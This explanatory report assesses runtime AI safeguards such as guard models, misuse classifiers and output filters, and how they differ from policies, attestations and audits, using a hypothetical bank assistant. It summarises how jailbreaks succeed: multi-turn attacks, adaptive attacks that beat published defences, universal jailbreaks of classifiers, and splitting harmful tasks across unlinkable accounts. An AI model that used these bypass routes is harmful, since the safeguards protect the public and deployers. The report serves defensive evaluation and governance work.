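Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 performed almost equally against single-message attacks. Over several turns, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded more than twice as often, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost first place to another model. Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok 4.1 Fast did worse by more than 54 percentage points, while three Amazon models did better. Multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded about 45 percentage points less often when its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, was on. Customers of a service built on that model would not normally know whether the deployer had switched this mode on.

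A test's definition of forbidden content can affect the results just as much. Pal and colleagues compared the judge they built for Uber with a general AI guard. The general guard approved 25.0% of the items it should have blocked, and Uber's judge approved 4.7%. Much of the difference probably comes from harmless requests outside an assistant's job. The general guard caught 57.3% of these, and Uber's judge caught 93.5%. A guard built to detect attacks and dangerous content may let a travel question through, so the gap might be much smaller on a test set of dangerous content alone. The team also wrote the test set themselves and left out instructions hidden in documents, which may be the main danger for a bank that accepts uploaded statements.

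Even with honest results for every category, the overall ranking depends on how the tester combines them. Consider two hypothetical guards:

| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content caught | 95% | 85% |
| Prompt injections caught | 70% | 90% |
| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | 4% | 1% |

If four fifths of the attacks in a test set are requests for harmful content and the rest are prompt injections, guard A catches 90% of them and guard B 86%. If the test set contains equal numbers of each, guard A catches 82.5% and guard B 87.5%. These figures leave out mistaken blocks. Of a million harmless requests, guard A would block 40,000 and guard B 10,000. So the bank should ask for each guard's catch rate on each type of attack and its rate of mistaken blocks, all measured at the same threshold. It should then weight these rates by how often it expects each type of attack and how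 much harm each kind of error does.

### Fixed test sets and attackers who adapt

A fixed test set is a list of prompts written before the test. Suppose a check stops 99% of 10,000 such prompts, leaving 100 that work. An attacker who finds one of these can reuse it and succeed close to 100% of the time. The score measures the average success rate of prepared attacks, but a bank that deploys the check also needs to know how long an attacker would have to search for a prompt that works.

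Prepared prompts are also a weak test because they were written or collected before anyone could see how the check being tested responds. An attacker can send a request, see whether the system blocks it, change the request and try again. Developers train new checks on published attacks, so those checks are most likely to stop the best-known prompts.

The prompts may also be weaker attacks than they appear. Only 0.5% of the prompts in Sharma and colleagues' sample got past both classifiers, but even a model with no safety training gave a substantially harmful answer to only about 16% of the same sample, because many testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the prototype. The 0.5% should therefore be compared with 16% rather than 100%.

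Defences can perform much worse when attackers adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had allowed almost no successful attacks in their developers' original tests. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In Cisco's tests, attacks spread over several turns succeeded about five times as often as single-message attacks against Claude Opus 4.5, and about nine times as often against GPT-5.4. Both models had low success rates for single-message attacks, and their developers had presumably prepared for multi-turn conversations.

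Repetition helps an attacker even without any learning. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), the success rate of prompt injection declined over time, but sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of only 6.7% per attempt would be enough for that:

1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 ≈ 0.50

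By the same formula, Gray Swan's 1.4% would become 13% after ten attempts and about 50% after 50. Real attempts are not independent. A tester who repeats one bad idea 50 times will do worse than the formula predicts, and one who learns from each refusal will do better.

Paid testers adapt too, so their results are more informative than those from a fixed test set, but they are only a sample of possible attackers. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their programme and add that testers were paid once they had extracted half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Some testers might have extracted more if they had been offered more money.

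### Two layers

Since no single check is reliable enough, developers use several. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that only 1% get through both. That is correct only if the layers' errors are independent. In general,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If two layers each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks and their errors are independent, the second layer catches 90 of the 100 that the first missed, and 10 (1%) get through. If half of each layer's misses are the same attacks, 50 (5%) get through, so the second layer halves the number of successful attacks instead of dividing it by ten. If both layers miss the same 100 attacks, the second layer catches nothing extra.

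The bank can estimate the overlap by running both layers on the same attacks and counting those that both miss. In Sharma and colleagues' sample, the output classifier stopped three quarters of the attacks that had got past the input classifier. Cunningham and colleagues got their best results by combining a probe with a separate classifier, but they chose the weights for each combination on the same attacks they used for the comparison, so their results somewhat overstate how well every combination performs.

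When the bank tests its layers on prepared attacks, it probably underestimates how often they would all miss the same request from an attacker who adapts, because such an attacker searches for requests that get past every layer. Two guard models trained on similar examples may share many misses, whereas a guard model and a refund limit share few.

Layers can also work at different stages. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a GovAI review by Duan, Kara and colleagues published in August 2026, describes five practices that developers use against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and cyberattacks. Developers act on the model by removing dangerous material from the training data and by training the model further once it has learned from that data. They act on the service by monitoring its use and controlling who has access. The fifth practice, evaluation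 before release, informs decisions about release and the design of the other safeguards. Content checks are one part of monitoring.

These practices should share fewer errors than two classifiers do. A user cannot extract a procedure that the model never learned, however cleverly they word the request, and an outsider cannot send requests to a service that admits only verified laboratories. However, a model can find the missing procedure in a document that the user supplies, and a verified user can be dishonest.

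### No failures in 3,000 trials

A supplier may report that its guard passed every test. How much that proves depends on the number of tests and on how the supplier chose them. If a guard fails at a rate p, and the trials are independent and random, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000,

0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05.

A guard that fails more than once per 1,000 trials on average has less than a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. If a guard does get through them, its supplier can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. More generally, the upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, so a limit of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials. A rate just under 0.1% would still mean almost 1,000 failures in a million similar cases.

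The calculation covers only cases like those in the test. If the supplier drew its 3,000 trials at random from English messages about card payments, the result does not cover Welsh messages, uploaded documents or questions about mortgages. It also does not cover the same customers a year later if they use the assistant differently by then. If the 3,000 trials are variations on 20 basic ideas, they are closer to 20 independent trials than to 3,000.

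Red-team results violate the formula's assumptions more severely, because testers build each attempt on the last, so the formula can be very misleading. Testers in the bounty programme for Anthropic's two-stage design made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. If those had been independent random trials, the success rate would have been below about one in 190,000 with 95% confidence. But Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this design, with substantial effort and automated tools.

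Counting people instead of attempts gives a more cautious and more useful upper limit on the success rate. About 183 people attacked the 2025 prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. If they were a random sample of similar attackers with similar time and rewards, up to about 1.6% of such attackers might succeed. This limit does not apply to attackers with much more time or skill, who are the greatest concern when the possible harm is a weapon.

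### Raising the attacker's cost

Developers and government testers answer that a check can be worth having even though experts can defeat it. An attack then takes more time and resources, which discourages some attackers and gives defenders time to respond.

There is good evidence that checks make attacks harder. The time the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed rose from 10 minutes to seven hours, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. FAR.AI's estimates differ by a factor of more than 100 between models on the market at the same time. Both measure the effort of professional testers, not how many real attackers give up, which is much harder to observe.

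Attacks can also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions in the form that two successful attacks on the older classifiers require. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four possible answers. An attacker without training could not tell which answers were wrong. However, the institute's experts extracted answers almost as accurate as those of an unguarded model, so a sufficiently good attack can avoid much of this loss. Cunningham and colleagues also expect that attackers can find methods that reduce accuracy less.

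Partial failure hinders an attacker most when a task has many steps. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model, based on their best tester, in which each step has a 60% chance of yielding a detailed answer and otherwise yields only partial information. If partial information were useless, the chance of completing ten independent steps would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But some partial answers help, and a method that works for one step is likely to work for the next, so the actual protection is weaker. The model doesn't apply to harms that need only one step, such as a leaked address or a wrongful refund.

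A serious objection is that once somebody publishes a working attack method, others can copy it with almost no effort. In the institute's 10-minute result, for example, the expert used a method that was already public. Attacks stay difficult only if the developer learns of new methods and blocks them quickly. Bounty programmes help developers do this, and the institute attributes recent progress partly to faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks.

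Attackers can also switch to a less protected model, so safeguards that cost $14,000 to break protect little if an equally capable model can be broken for $300. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are especially hard to protect because users can switch off any separate check and cheaply remove trained refusal. Developers also cannot repair these models once they are public.

The institute answers that strong safeguards on the most capable models still create what it calls an adaptation buffer, a period in which defenders know about a dangerous capability but malicious users can't yet make practical use of it. Governments and companies can use that period to prepare. Its length depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind. The institute's December 2025 report put the lag at four to eight months, and Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*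 (2026), put it at about three months in December 2026. Three months is enough to repair software but probably not to stockpile a vaccine. The buffer could last longer if developers of open-weight models removed dangerous material from the training data, an approach for which the institute reports early but promising evidence.

The bank is in a better position because its attackers mostly want money, and it can calculate how much they could gain. Suppose a fraudster has to spend £10,000 to find wording that reliably gets past the bank's guard, and refunds are limited to £50 per account per month. The fraudster needs 200 accounts to recover the £10,000 if the bank notices the pattern and retrains the guard within a month, but only 34 if the bank takes six months.

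## Harms that runtime controls do not meet

The bank can retrain its guard against a fraudster's wording because that wording passes through the guard, but some harms come from text that never reaches it. Suppose an employee with 40 complaints to answer by Friday pastes them, with names and account numbers, into a free chatbot on her own phone. Even a perfect detector of personal data at the bank would not stop the customers' details from leaving, because nothing she types on the phone passes through the detector.

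A better control would mistakenly pass fewer forbidden items, but it wouldn't help with harms that never reach it. The bank also won't find these harms in the control's error rates, which count only the items that the control examined.

### Use outside the bank's systems

The free chatbot probably has runtime controls, but they enforce its owner's rules, and the owner doesn't know what the bank forbids. The bank can block chatbot sites on work computers but not on private phones, and it can discipline staff. An approved assistant that handles complaints well would probably help more than either measure, since the employee only wanted to save time.

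A fraudster who runs an open-weight model on his own computer avoids every supplier's controls and can have the model write letters that imitate a bank's. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that nobody can recall such a model after its release. The developer therefore has to act before then. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute consider it especially important to remove dangerous material from the training data, and to measure the risk through audits with full access to the model before deciding on release. They describe these ratings as their best guess. The Centre for Future Generations, which published *Beyond the Binary*, proposes releasing weights in tiers, with wider access for models shown to be safe and restrictions where there is a credible threat of misuse.

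These limits work better against dangerous knowledge than against fraud. A developer can leave weapons research out of the training data, but a model that writes good letters for honest customers can also write them for fraudsters. Limits on release also do nothing about models that people have already downloaded. The bank has to stop this fraud when the victim tries to pay, and the police have to find the fraudster.

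The same is true of illegal images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material online, found more AI-generated images of this kind in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Some may have come from hosted services whose filters failed, so the increase doesn't measure this gap alone. Either way, once an image is circulating, only hotlines, website operators and the police can act on it.

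### Harm spread over accounts and answers

Suppose one person controls 200 accounts at the bank and claims a £45 refund on each. Every claim is below the £50 limit and every account stays within its monthly allowance, but the bank loses £9,000. The refund check applies its rule correctly each time, but it does not have the information that the 200 customers are one person. The bank could get that information from identity checks when accounts are opened, or from records showing that the money is all moved to the same place.

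Answers that are harmless separately can also cause harm when combined. A bank may want its assistant to tell customers how staff confirm a caller's identity, how to replace a lost phone, and when a new payee can receive a large transfer. Someone who collected these answers could use them to plan the takeover of another person's account. If the questions came in one conversation, a check that reads the whole conversation might detect the pattern, but nothing in any single message would justify blocking it.

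Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a service cannot reliably detect a harmful task split into requests from accounts it cannot connect. Three accounts might each request one part of such a task. They could belong to a single attacker who combines the answers elsewhere, or to three strangers who each need one part for ordinary work. If the requests, accounts and timing are the same, any defence will treat both cases the same way. Neither a better classifier nor a probe on the model's activations helps, because both work from the same requests and cannot reveal who combines the answers.

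How much protection is still possible depends on the innocent users. If most people with a legitimate need for these parts have established accounts, the service can be strict with new ones. If many of them are new too, it has to treat them and the attacker alike. Suppose a task has four parts, and the service is willing to block at most 1% of legitimate requests for each part. It then blocks each of the attacker's requests with a probability of at most 1%, so the chance that it blocks at least one is no more than

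4 × 0.01 = 4%.

An attacker who needs four requests to get through, each with a 1% chance of being blocked, succeeds at least 96% of the time. If the attacker can make each request twice, and the two decisions are independent, the chance of failure falls to at most 4 × 0.01² = 0.04%.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 91 tasks that language models refuse when asked directly. They also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. A defence was allowed to block at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten defences stopped the attacks within those limits, including one that had an exact list of which request supplied which part. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time with one attempt and always with two. In another test, an attacker who could learn from the service's decisions succeeded 99.4% of the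 time, compared with 47.2% for one who couldn't.

These percentages don't apply to harmful tasks in general, because Sun and colleagues selected tasks that divide into permitted parts and that the attacker's own model could not complete alone. Their result also assumes that the attacker can get new accounts that the service cannot link to the old ones. As defenses, they suggest linking identities reliably, imposing a cost on each new identity, or controlling how people use the answers. A bank that verifies its customers can already do much of this linking, but a chatbot service that requires only an email address cannot.

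### A correct answer used later

A man asks the bank's assistant how to obtain power of attorney over his aunt's account. The assistant explains the procedure, and he helps her with her bills for a year. Then he loses his job and takes her savings. No check on the answer could have prevented this, because the answer was correct and he may not have intended harm when he asked.

GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* divides misuse into three stages, which different measures can target. In the first, a malicious person gains the capability to cause harm, and a model's safeguards can sometimes prevent that. If a nephew asks a model to explain power of attorney so that he can steal from his aunt, withholding the explanation would be a poor safeguard, because many honest relatives need it. The bank can instead watch for unusual withdrawals from the aunt's account. In England, the Office of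 the Public Guardian can investigate the nephew, and the police can prosecute him.

Developers accept a similar limit for much more serious harms. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of leading AI developers. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) describes safeguards against biological misuse and stresses that measures in wider society must complement them. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, which may stop someone whether they got the necessary knowledge from a model, a textbook or a colleague.

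### When the deployer is the adversary

A deployer chooses the rules and thresholds of its controls and can often switch them off. A company that sells worthless investments could run its assistant without a filter, or turn the filter on only during inspections.

Another party's control can still restrict such a company. According to Ansari, Google's cloud platform checks images sent to the Anthropic models it hosts for suspected child sexual abuse, in addition to Anthropic's own filtering. Deployers cannot configure such a check, but they can avoid it by running another model on their own servers.

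A September 2026 study by Ansari examines how far such measures can work against different adversaries. It covers 20 mechanisms for governing AI systems in use. Six monitor what a system does, for instance by tracing requests to an account. Seven verify claims about the system, such as which model produced an answer. The other seven enforce limits, including output filters, caps on request rates, and suspension of a customer's access.

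Ansari first rated how ready each of the 20 mechanisms is, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen received the top rating, which means that a major provider already runs the underlying technology in commercial production. Two need further integration, two need research, and one is speculative. The top rating doesn't mean that a regulator could rely on the mechanism. For example, providers already count tokens for billing, but this doesn't prove that they report the counts honestly.

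Ansari then rated every mechanism against developers, deployers, users and people who fine-tune models, each at three levels of capability. The possible ratings were adequate, partial, inadequate and not applicable. The results for users and deployers differ considerably:

| Adversary's capability | Mechanisms adequate against a user, out of 20 | Mechanisms adequate against a deployer, out of 20 |
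|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High, such as a state | 3 | 0 |

Output filtering is adequate only against low-capability users and deployers. Against a state acting as deployer, 17 mechanisms are inadequate and three offer partial protection: rate limits, cryptographic signatures on tool calls, and hardware that can prove what software it is running.

A second rater, an engineer from another field, checked the readiness ratings of seven randomly chosen mechanisms. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one step on the others, where the engineer was more cautious. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. It compares the observed agreement, here 5/7, with the agreement expected from how often each rater used each rating, here 19/49:

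κ = (5/7 − 19/49) / (1 − 19/49) ≈ 0.53

A version that penalises small disagreements less than large ones gives 0.74, the figure in the study's abstract. Ansari chose that version in advance, but with only seven mechanisms, changing one rating shifts the result by about 0.13.

A bigger weakness is that nobody checked the ratings against adversaries, so every number in the table depends on one person's judgement. The supplier evidence also came from keyword searches, not a full reading of the documentation. I still expect other raters to agree about the state.

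Most of the mechanisms run on a commercial provider's platform, which a state with its own copy of a model and its own servers doesn't need. The difference between nine and two for less capable deployers depends much more on how Ansari applied the labels.

A regulator with powers to inspect and fine can act against a dishonest company in its territory. For states, Ansari points to controls on the chips themselves, export controls on chips and model weights, and international agreements.

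### The wrong rule enforced perfectly

An honest deployer whose filter enforces its rule exactly can also cause harm if the rule is wrong. Suppose a pharmacy blocks all text about overdoses from its AI assistant, fearing that someone will use it for self-harm. A father writes that his daughter swallowed a lot of paracetamol last night but seems fine this morning. The model replies that she needs to go to hospital at once because liver damage can develop before symptoms appear, but the filter withholds the reply, as the rule requires.

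This block doesn't count as a false positive, because the rule forbids the text. The pharmacy could therefore measure an error rate of zero and never learn of the harm. The father can't report it because he doesn't know what the blocked answer contained. Amer and colleagues make the general point that telling users a filter exists doesn't tell them what they have lost. They present withheld warnings and remedies as possibilities to assess and don't claim that any real filter has withheld one.

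Amer and colleagues argue that high stakes are as much a reason to examine what blocking prevents as they are to block anything doubtful. A strict filter can still be justified for instructions on making a nerve agent, because very few people need them, whereas many parents may need advice about an overdose.

Amer and colleagues note that a filter may avoid this harm without passing every useful answer, if it guarantees that at least one output meeting each important need gets through. The pharmacy could show the emergency number and an instruction to seek help immediately whenever the filter blocks a message about an overdose.

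The pharmacy still has to discover that the rule needs this exception. Amer and colleagues argue that people must be able to challenge a policy without depending on what the policy lets them see, and that reviewers need the information, time and authority to change it. A pharmacist could regularly read a sample of blocked answers, and hospitals could report cases where the assistant failed to help.

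### The privacy cost of linking conversations

A pharmacist who reviews blocked answers will read about people's illnesses. Detecting harm spread over several sessions requires much more information, because the service has to keep and connect conversations before anyone can tell which ones matter. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes retrieving related requests from a wider store of past queries before classifying a new one, which means storing queries from many people, most of whom will have done nothing wrong.

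How long a provider keeps its records limits what it can detect. According to documentation Ansari collected in May 2026, OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers could arrange for it to retain no data. Google's standard period for logged prompts was 90 days. Neither period would cover a pattern that took six months to develop, but keeping all records longer would expose more people if the records leaked or an employee misused them.

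Links can also be wrong. If a service treats everyone on one home internet connection as the same person, a nurse's questions about drug doses and her son's questions about poisons in a detective novel may look like one person's plan. If it links too cautiously, it misses real combinations.

Ansari considers anti-money-laundering rules the closest existing model for monitoring AI services. Banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and more than 200 jurisdictions take part, which makes it harder to escape the rules by moving money abroad. But a payment record usually reveals less than a conversation about a divorce or an illness. Ansari therefore compares monitoring individual queries to surveillance of communications, and considers it unsettled whether laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation permit monitoring as detailed as enforcement would need.

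For refunds, the bank can avoid most of this loss of privacy by comparing amounts, dates and verified identities across accounts without reading what any customer wrote. The provider of a general assistant has no similar way to check combined answers. It has a reasonable case for linking conversations about a few subjects where the harm could be catastrophic, such as biological weapons, if it restricts access to the records and deletes them on a fixed date. For ordinary subjects the case is weak, because every user would lose privacy while an attacker with unlinkable accounts could still escape detection.

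## How runtime controls differ from policies, attestations and audits

The employee who pasted 40 complaints into a free chatbot bypassed every runtime control at the bank, but she probably broke a written rule. Such rules, along with contracts, assessments and audits, are governance instruments. They direct people or give them assurance but do not handle live requests. They can influence behaviour where no filter runs, but they can also look complete on paper while a filter is failing.

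### The main governance instruments

A usage policy states who may use an AI system and for what. A contract term is a promise that one party can enforce against another, such as a supplier's promise to give a bank 30 days' notice before it changes the model. In an impact assessment, the bank works out whom its AI assistant could harm and how, usually before launch. In an audit, an independent auditor examines evidence against set criteria. An organisational attestation is a signed statement by managers or an auditor about an organisation's controls. A certificate is a certification body's statement that an organisation or product meets a published standard.

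| Instrument | What it changes | Through whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | What staff and customers try to do | Its readers, and the managers who discipline them | Days to months |
| Contract term | What a supplier does, and who pays if it fails | The supplier's staff, lawyers and courts | Weeks to years |
| Impact assessment | Whether the bank launches, and in what form | Project managers and directors | Before launch or a major change |
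| Organisational attestation | How far a buyer relies on a supplier | Managers, auditors and the buyer | Usually once a year |
| Certificate | Whether a supplier qualifies for a contract | The certification body and purchasing staff | At award, renewal or withdrawal |
| Audit | Which faults managers know about and repair | Auditors, then engineers | Weeks to months |

In every row, somebody has to read something and act on it before the assistant's behaviour changes. By contrast, the £50 rule stops a refund within milliseconds, and the money does not move while the refund waits for approval, which may take an hour.

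### Two meanings of attestation

Suppose a software company runs the assistant on the bank's behalf. The bank may ask it for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a service company's controls. According to the Journal of Accountancy, these reports let organisations oversee the providers they outsource work to. The company's managers make an assertion about their own system, and the accountant examines it. According to a comparison of such reports published by the US Department of Labor (2022), the subject matter includes the description of the system and the design and operating effectiveness of its controls.

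A cryptographic attestation comes from a machine. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) describes the process for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. When the machine starts, each layer of software measures the next before starting it, typically by computing a fingerprint, a short number that changes if any part of the software changes. A protected component signs these measurements. A second system, the verifier, compares them with reference values for the approved software and issues a result. The relying party, the system that must decide whether to trust the machine, then applies its own policy to that result.

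Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a bank system that refuses to do business with any machine not known to be in a good state. They add "for some value of 'good'", because people have to choose the reference values and the policy. The attestation can prove that the supplier's machine started with version 4.2 of the fraud filter, but not that this version recognises fraud.

An auditor can examine things that no fingerprint covers, such as whether anyone responds when the filter raises an alarm. But the auditor relies on samples and partly on what people say, and the report may be a year old when the bank reads it. A machine can produce new evidence for every connection, though that evidence is less useful if the bank suspects the supplier itself, since Ansari lists subverting attestation among the things a hostile deployer might do.

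### The removal test

A simple test for telling runtime controls from most other governance instruments is whether removing one would change how the system handles the next request that the instrument is meant to govern. Removing a refund check, for example, would change how the system handles a refund request but not a question about opening hours.

If the bank loses its usage policy, the supplier's certificate and the last audit report, the assistant will still process the next refund exactly as before. The harm comes later, when new staff never learn the rules and nobody repairs the faults the auditor found. But if the bank deletes the £50 rule, nothing will stop the assistant from paying the next £900 refund. Five cases are harder to classify.

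**A system prompt that states the rules** passes the removal test, because without it the model receives different text and may well answer differently. But the prompt examines nothing, so it is not a runtime control, which shows that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient.

The word "policy" can refer to both a written document and the code that enforces it. For example, a company's directors adopt a document requiring approval for refunds above £50, and an engineer writes a rule that enforces this in the company's AI assistant. The assistant would still apply the limit if the document were deleted, but not if the rule were. The document and the rule can also differ. If the directors lower the limit to £30 on Monday and the engineer doesn't update the software until Friday, the assistant pays £40 refunds without approval until then. Some systems load the policy directly from a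 machine-readable file, which makes that file part of the control.

A bank employee suspends a fraudster's account after reading last month's records. The login check reads the list of suspended accounts and blocks the fraudster. If the bank lifts the suspension tonight, the fraudster's first request tomorrow gets through. The login check is the runtime control, and the suspension is an entry in the list it uses. The employee made that decision outside the path of any request, and without the check, the suspension would not stop the fraudster from logging in.

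A person can be part of a runtime control. If nobody is there to approve an £80 refund, the application either holds it or pays it unexamined, and either result may differ from what the approver would have decided. Her training manual is not a runtime control, because she works from memory and would judge the next case the same way without it.

A gateway that refuses machines without a valid cryptographic attestation is a runtime control, because removing it would let requests from unapproved machines reach the bank's payment system. The gateway checks the sender but not the amount, so an approved machine can still request a wrongful refund. The attestation is the evidence that the gateway uses. If the bank only filed it for its auditor, it would have no effect on the request.

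### Whether an unenforced policy is a control

Writers on AI security often argue that a policy is not a control unless the system enforces it. An article published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, argues that an AI system is governed only when it can detect a risk as it arises and then allow, constrain, escalate or stop the action. According to the article, most companies can record what their AI systems do but cannot interrupt them, and some can score the risk of an action correctly, but the action proceeds because no runtime component uses the score.

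Some of the disagreement is about words. In *From Guardrails to Governance*, Parwani (2026), who heads AI security products at a supplier, uses "guardrails" for checks on language and "governance" for checks on tool calls. The £50 rule is therefore governance in Parwani's terms but a guardrail in MITRE's. A reader who moves between the two could easily mistake a company's good software for good governance.

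The argument itself has four steps:

1. A control is something that changes what happens.
2. An AI system does not read the bank's policy documents, so a document cannot change how it handles a request.
3. Unless software enforces a policy, the system therefore behaves as if the policy did not exist.
4. So a policy that the system does not enforce is not a control.

The second step is correct except for policies that somebody copies into the prompt. The third is correct for a running system that nobody changes. The first step is weak because "what happens" can mean either what happens to one request or how much harm occurs overall. The argument depends on the first meaning, but risk standards use the second and count any measure that maintains or modifies risk as a control.

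Auditors also use the wider meaning. *AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, lists policies on significant business practices among the controls that operate across a whole company. It states that some of these controls help prevent or detect errors only indirectly.

Policies can reduce harm indirectly because people follow many rules that no machine enforces. Suppose 200 of the bank's employees would paste customers' details into an outside chatbot without a rule against it, and only 80 do so after the bank bans the practice and explains why. The ban has prevented 60% of these leaks, including those from private phones on which the bank runs no software. Gartner's *AI Governance Requires More Than Policies* makes the more moderate and defensible claim that policies set expectations and remain important, but cannot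 enforce behaviour while an AI system is operating.

The stronger claim is nearly right when no person stands between a request and its result. A bank employee can read a rule against disclosing account details and follow it. When the bank gives her job to an AI assistant, no employee is there to apply the rule, so the bank has to rebuild in software whatever protection the rule provided. Otherwise, the bank's policies may lose most of their effect even if their wording stays the same.

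A bank with no check on refunds cannot make up for it with a policy on treating customers' money carefully, even though the policy is a control in the wider sense. Under AS 2201, one control can compensate for a weakness in another only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a material error, and such a policy is far too general to do that.

NHI Mgmt Group's *AI governance needs runtime proof not green checkmarks* argues that attestations and questionnaires show what an organisation intends, not how its AI systems behaved, and that there is "no credible control" without evidence. It gives the example of a supplier that changes its model or the country where it processes data after the customer has approved the service, which a questionnaire completed before the change will not reveal. However, the £50 rule stops large refunds whether or not anyone keeps evidence of it. The evidence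 matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on the rule. Some attestations also show more than intent, because they rest on tests of what a system did.

### Designed, installed and working

Auditors assess separately whether a control is well designed, whether the organisation has installed it, and whether it worked throughout a period. Under AS 2201, a control is well designed if it would prevent or detect the relevant errors when competent people operate it as prescribed. It operates effectively if it works as designed and the people who operate it have the necessary authority and skill. The standard covers financial reporting, but the distinction between design and operation also applies to a filter.

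SOC reports come in two types that reflect the same distinction. According to Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*, a Type 1 report covers whether controls are suitably designed and in place, but not whether they operated effectively. A Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, usually 12 months but sometimes as short as six or as long as 18.

For the filter that keeps full card numbers out of the assistant's answers, the bank would need the following evidence:

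| Question | Evidence | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Is the filter well designed? | The written rule, a diagram of the request's path, and results on test answers | It misses numbers written out in words |
| Is it installed? | The live settings, and a dummy card number sent through the live system | It labels answers but blocks none |
| Did it work all year? | A record for every answer of whether the filter ran, which version ran and what it did, with a list of outages and changes | It was off for three days in March |

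A conversation transcript is not enough for the last row. ISACA's *The AI Audit Trail From AI Policy to AI Proof* lists questions a transcript leaves open, including what the system retrieved, whether a policy check ran, and whether anything bypassed it. If the transcript contains an answer without a card number, the filter may have passed the answer or never run.

AS 2201 ranks an auditor's tests by how much evidence they usually produce, from least to most: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. An engineer's assurance that the filter is on would not be enough to show that it works. The standard also treats automated controls as generally less risky than manual ones if the company's general IT controls, such as limits on who can change the software, are effective. An auditor who has tested the £50 rule a few times and confirmed that nobody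 changed it has good grounds to expect the same result for every other refund. A few tests of a guard model provide much less assurance, because its errors depend on the wording of each message.

### A true attestation and a failing filter

An auditor can sign an accurate Type 2 report on a filter that failed for part of the year. KirkpatrickPrice's *What is a SOC 2 Audit?*, by a firm that performs these audits, explains that the auditor examines a sample of days from the period. Suppose the card filter was off for three days, and the auditor picks 25 of the year's 365 days at random. The probability that the sample contains none of the three is

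(340/365) × (339/364) × (338/363) ≈ 0.81.

The auditor therefore has about a four in five chance of missing the failure. If the assistant gives 20,000 answers a day, 60,000 reached customers unfiltered. A list of outages would reveal the failure, unless the fault that stopped the filter also stopped the logging.

Finding one of those days would not necessarily change the auditor's conclusion. AS 2201 requires the auditor to consider what a deviation means, but a control can count as effective without operating perfectly, because an audit gives reasonable, not absolute, assurance. This is sensible for a control on financial reporting, since a later check may correct the error before the company publishes its accounts. A leaked card number cannot be recalled, so the bank may want a stricter limit on deviations.

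A content check can also run every time and still fail. Suppose the supplier correctly attests that the approved version of its fraud filter examined all two million messages last year. In May, fraudsters changed their wording, and the filter has missed 30% of their claims since then. The auditor reruns the filter on 60 stored messages and gets the original verdict each time. This confirms that the filter operated as designed, but rerunning the same software on the same text normally repeats its mistakes. A cryptographic attestation would also not reveal the missed claims, because it would confirm only that the supplier was running the approved filter.

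To find the claims the filter missed, someone has to read a sample of messages and judge them without relying on the filter's results. The bank can require this by including a maximum error rate in the description of the control, for example that the filter misses at most 5% of fraudulent claims each quarter. The auditor then has to test whether the filter met that limit before reporting that the control worked.

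### Whether runtime enforcement can replace governance

Runtime control software can apply a rule to every request and record the result. Aligne AI, which sells such software, states in *Runtime Governance for GenAI* (2026) that runtime enforcement does not replace governance by policy, because policy determines whether an organisation should deploy the system at all.

People also have to choose the rule. The payment software can compare an amount with £50, but it cannot decide whether customers with a £60 claim should have to wait for an employee. People also have to assign responsibility for the controls. The ISACA article on intervention proposes that security staff set the objectives and the thresholds for escalation, platform engineers build the shared checks, and application teams connect their tools to them. If one of these groups assumes that another is responsible, a tool may go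 live without a check.

Finally, whoever operates a control can usually switch it off. During a busy week, a manager at the bank might disable the fraud filter to clear a backlog of refunds. The filter cannot prevent this, but a rule requiring two people to approve such a change might, and so might the prospect of an auditor finding it.

### Anthropic's release pause

In November 2026, Anthropic made a governance decision that depended on the quality of a runtime control. Amodei (2026), who leads the company, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable kind, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes his explanation that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that Anthropic thinks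 more capable models require.

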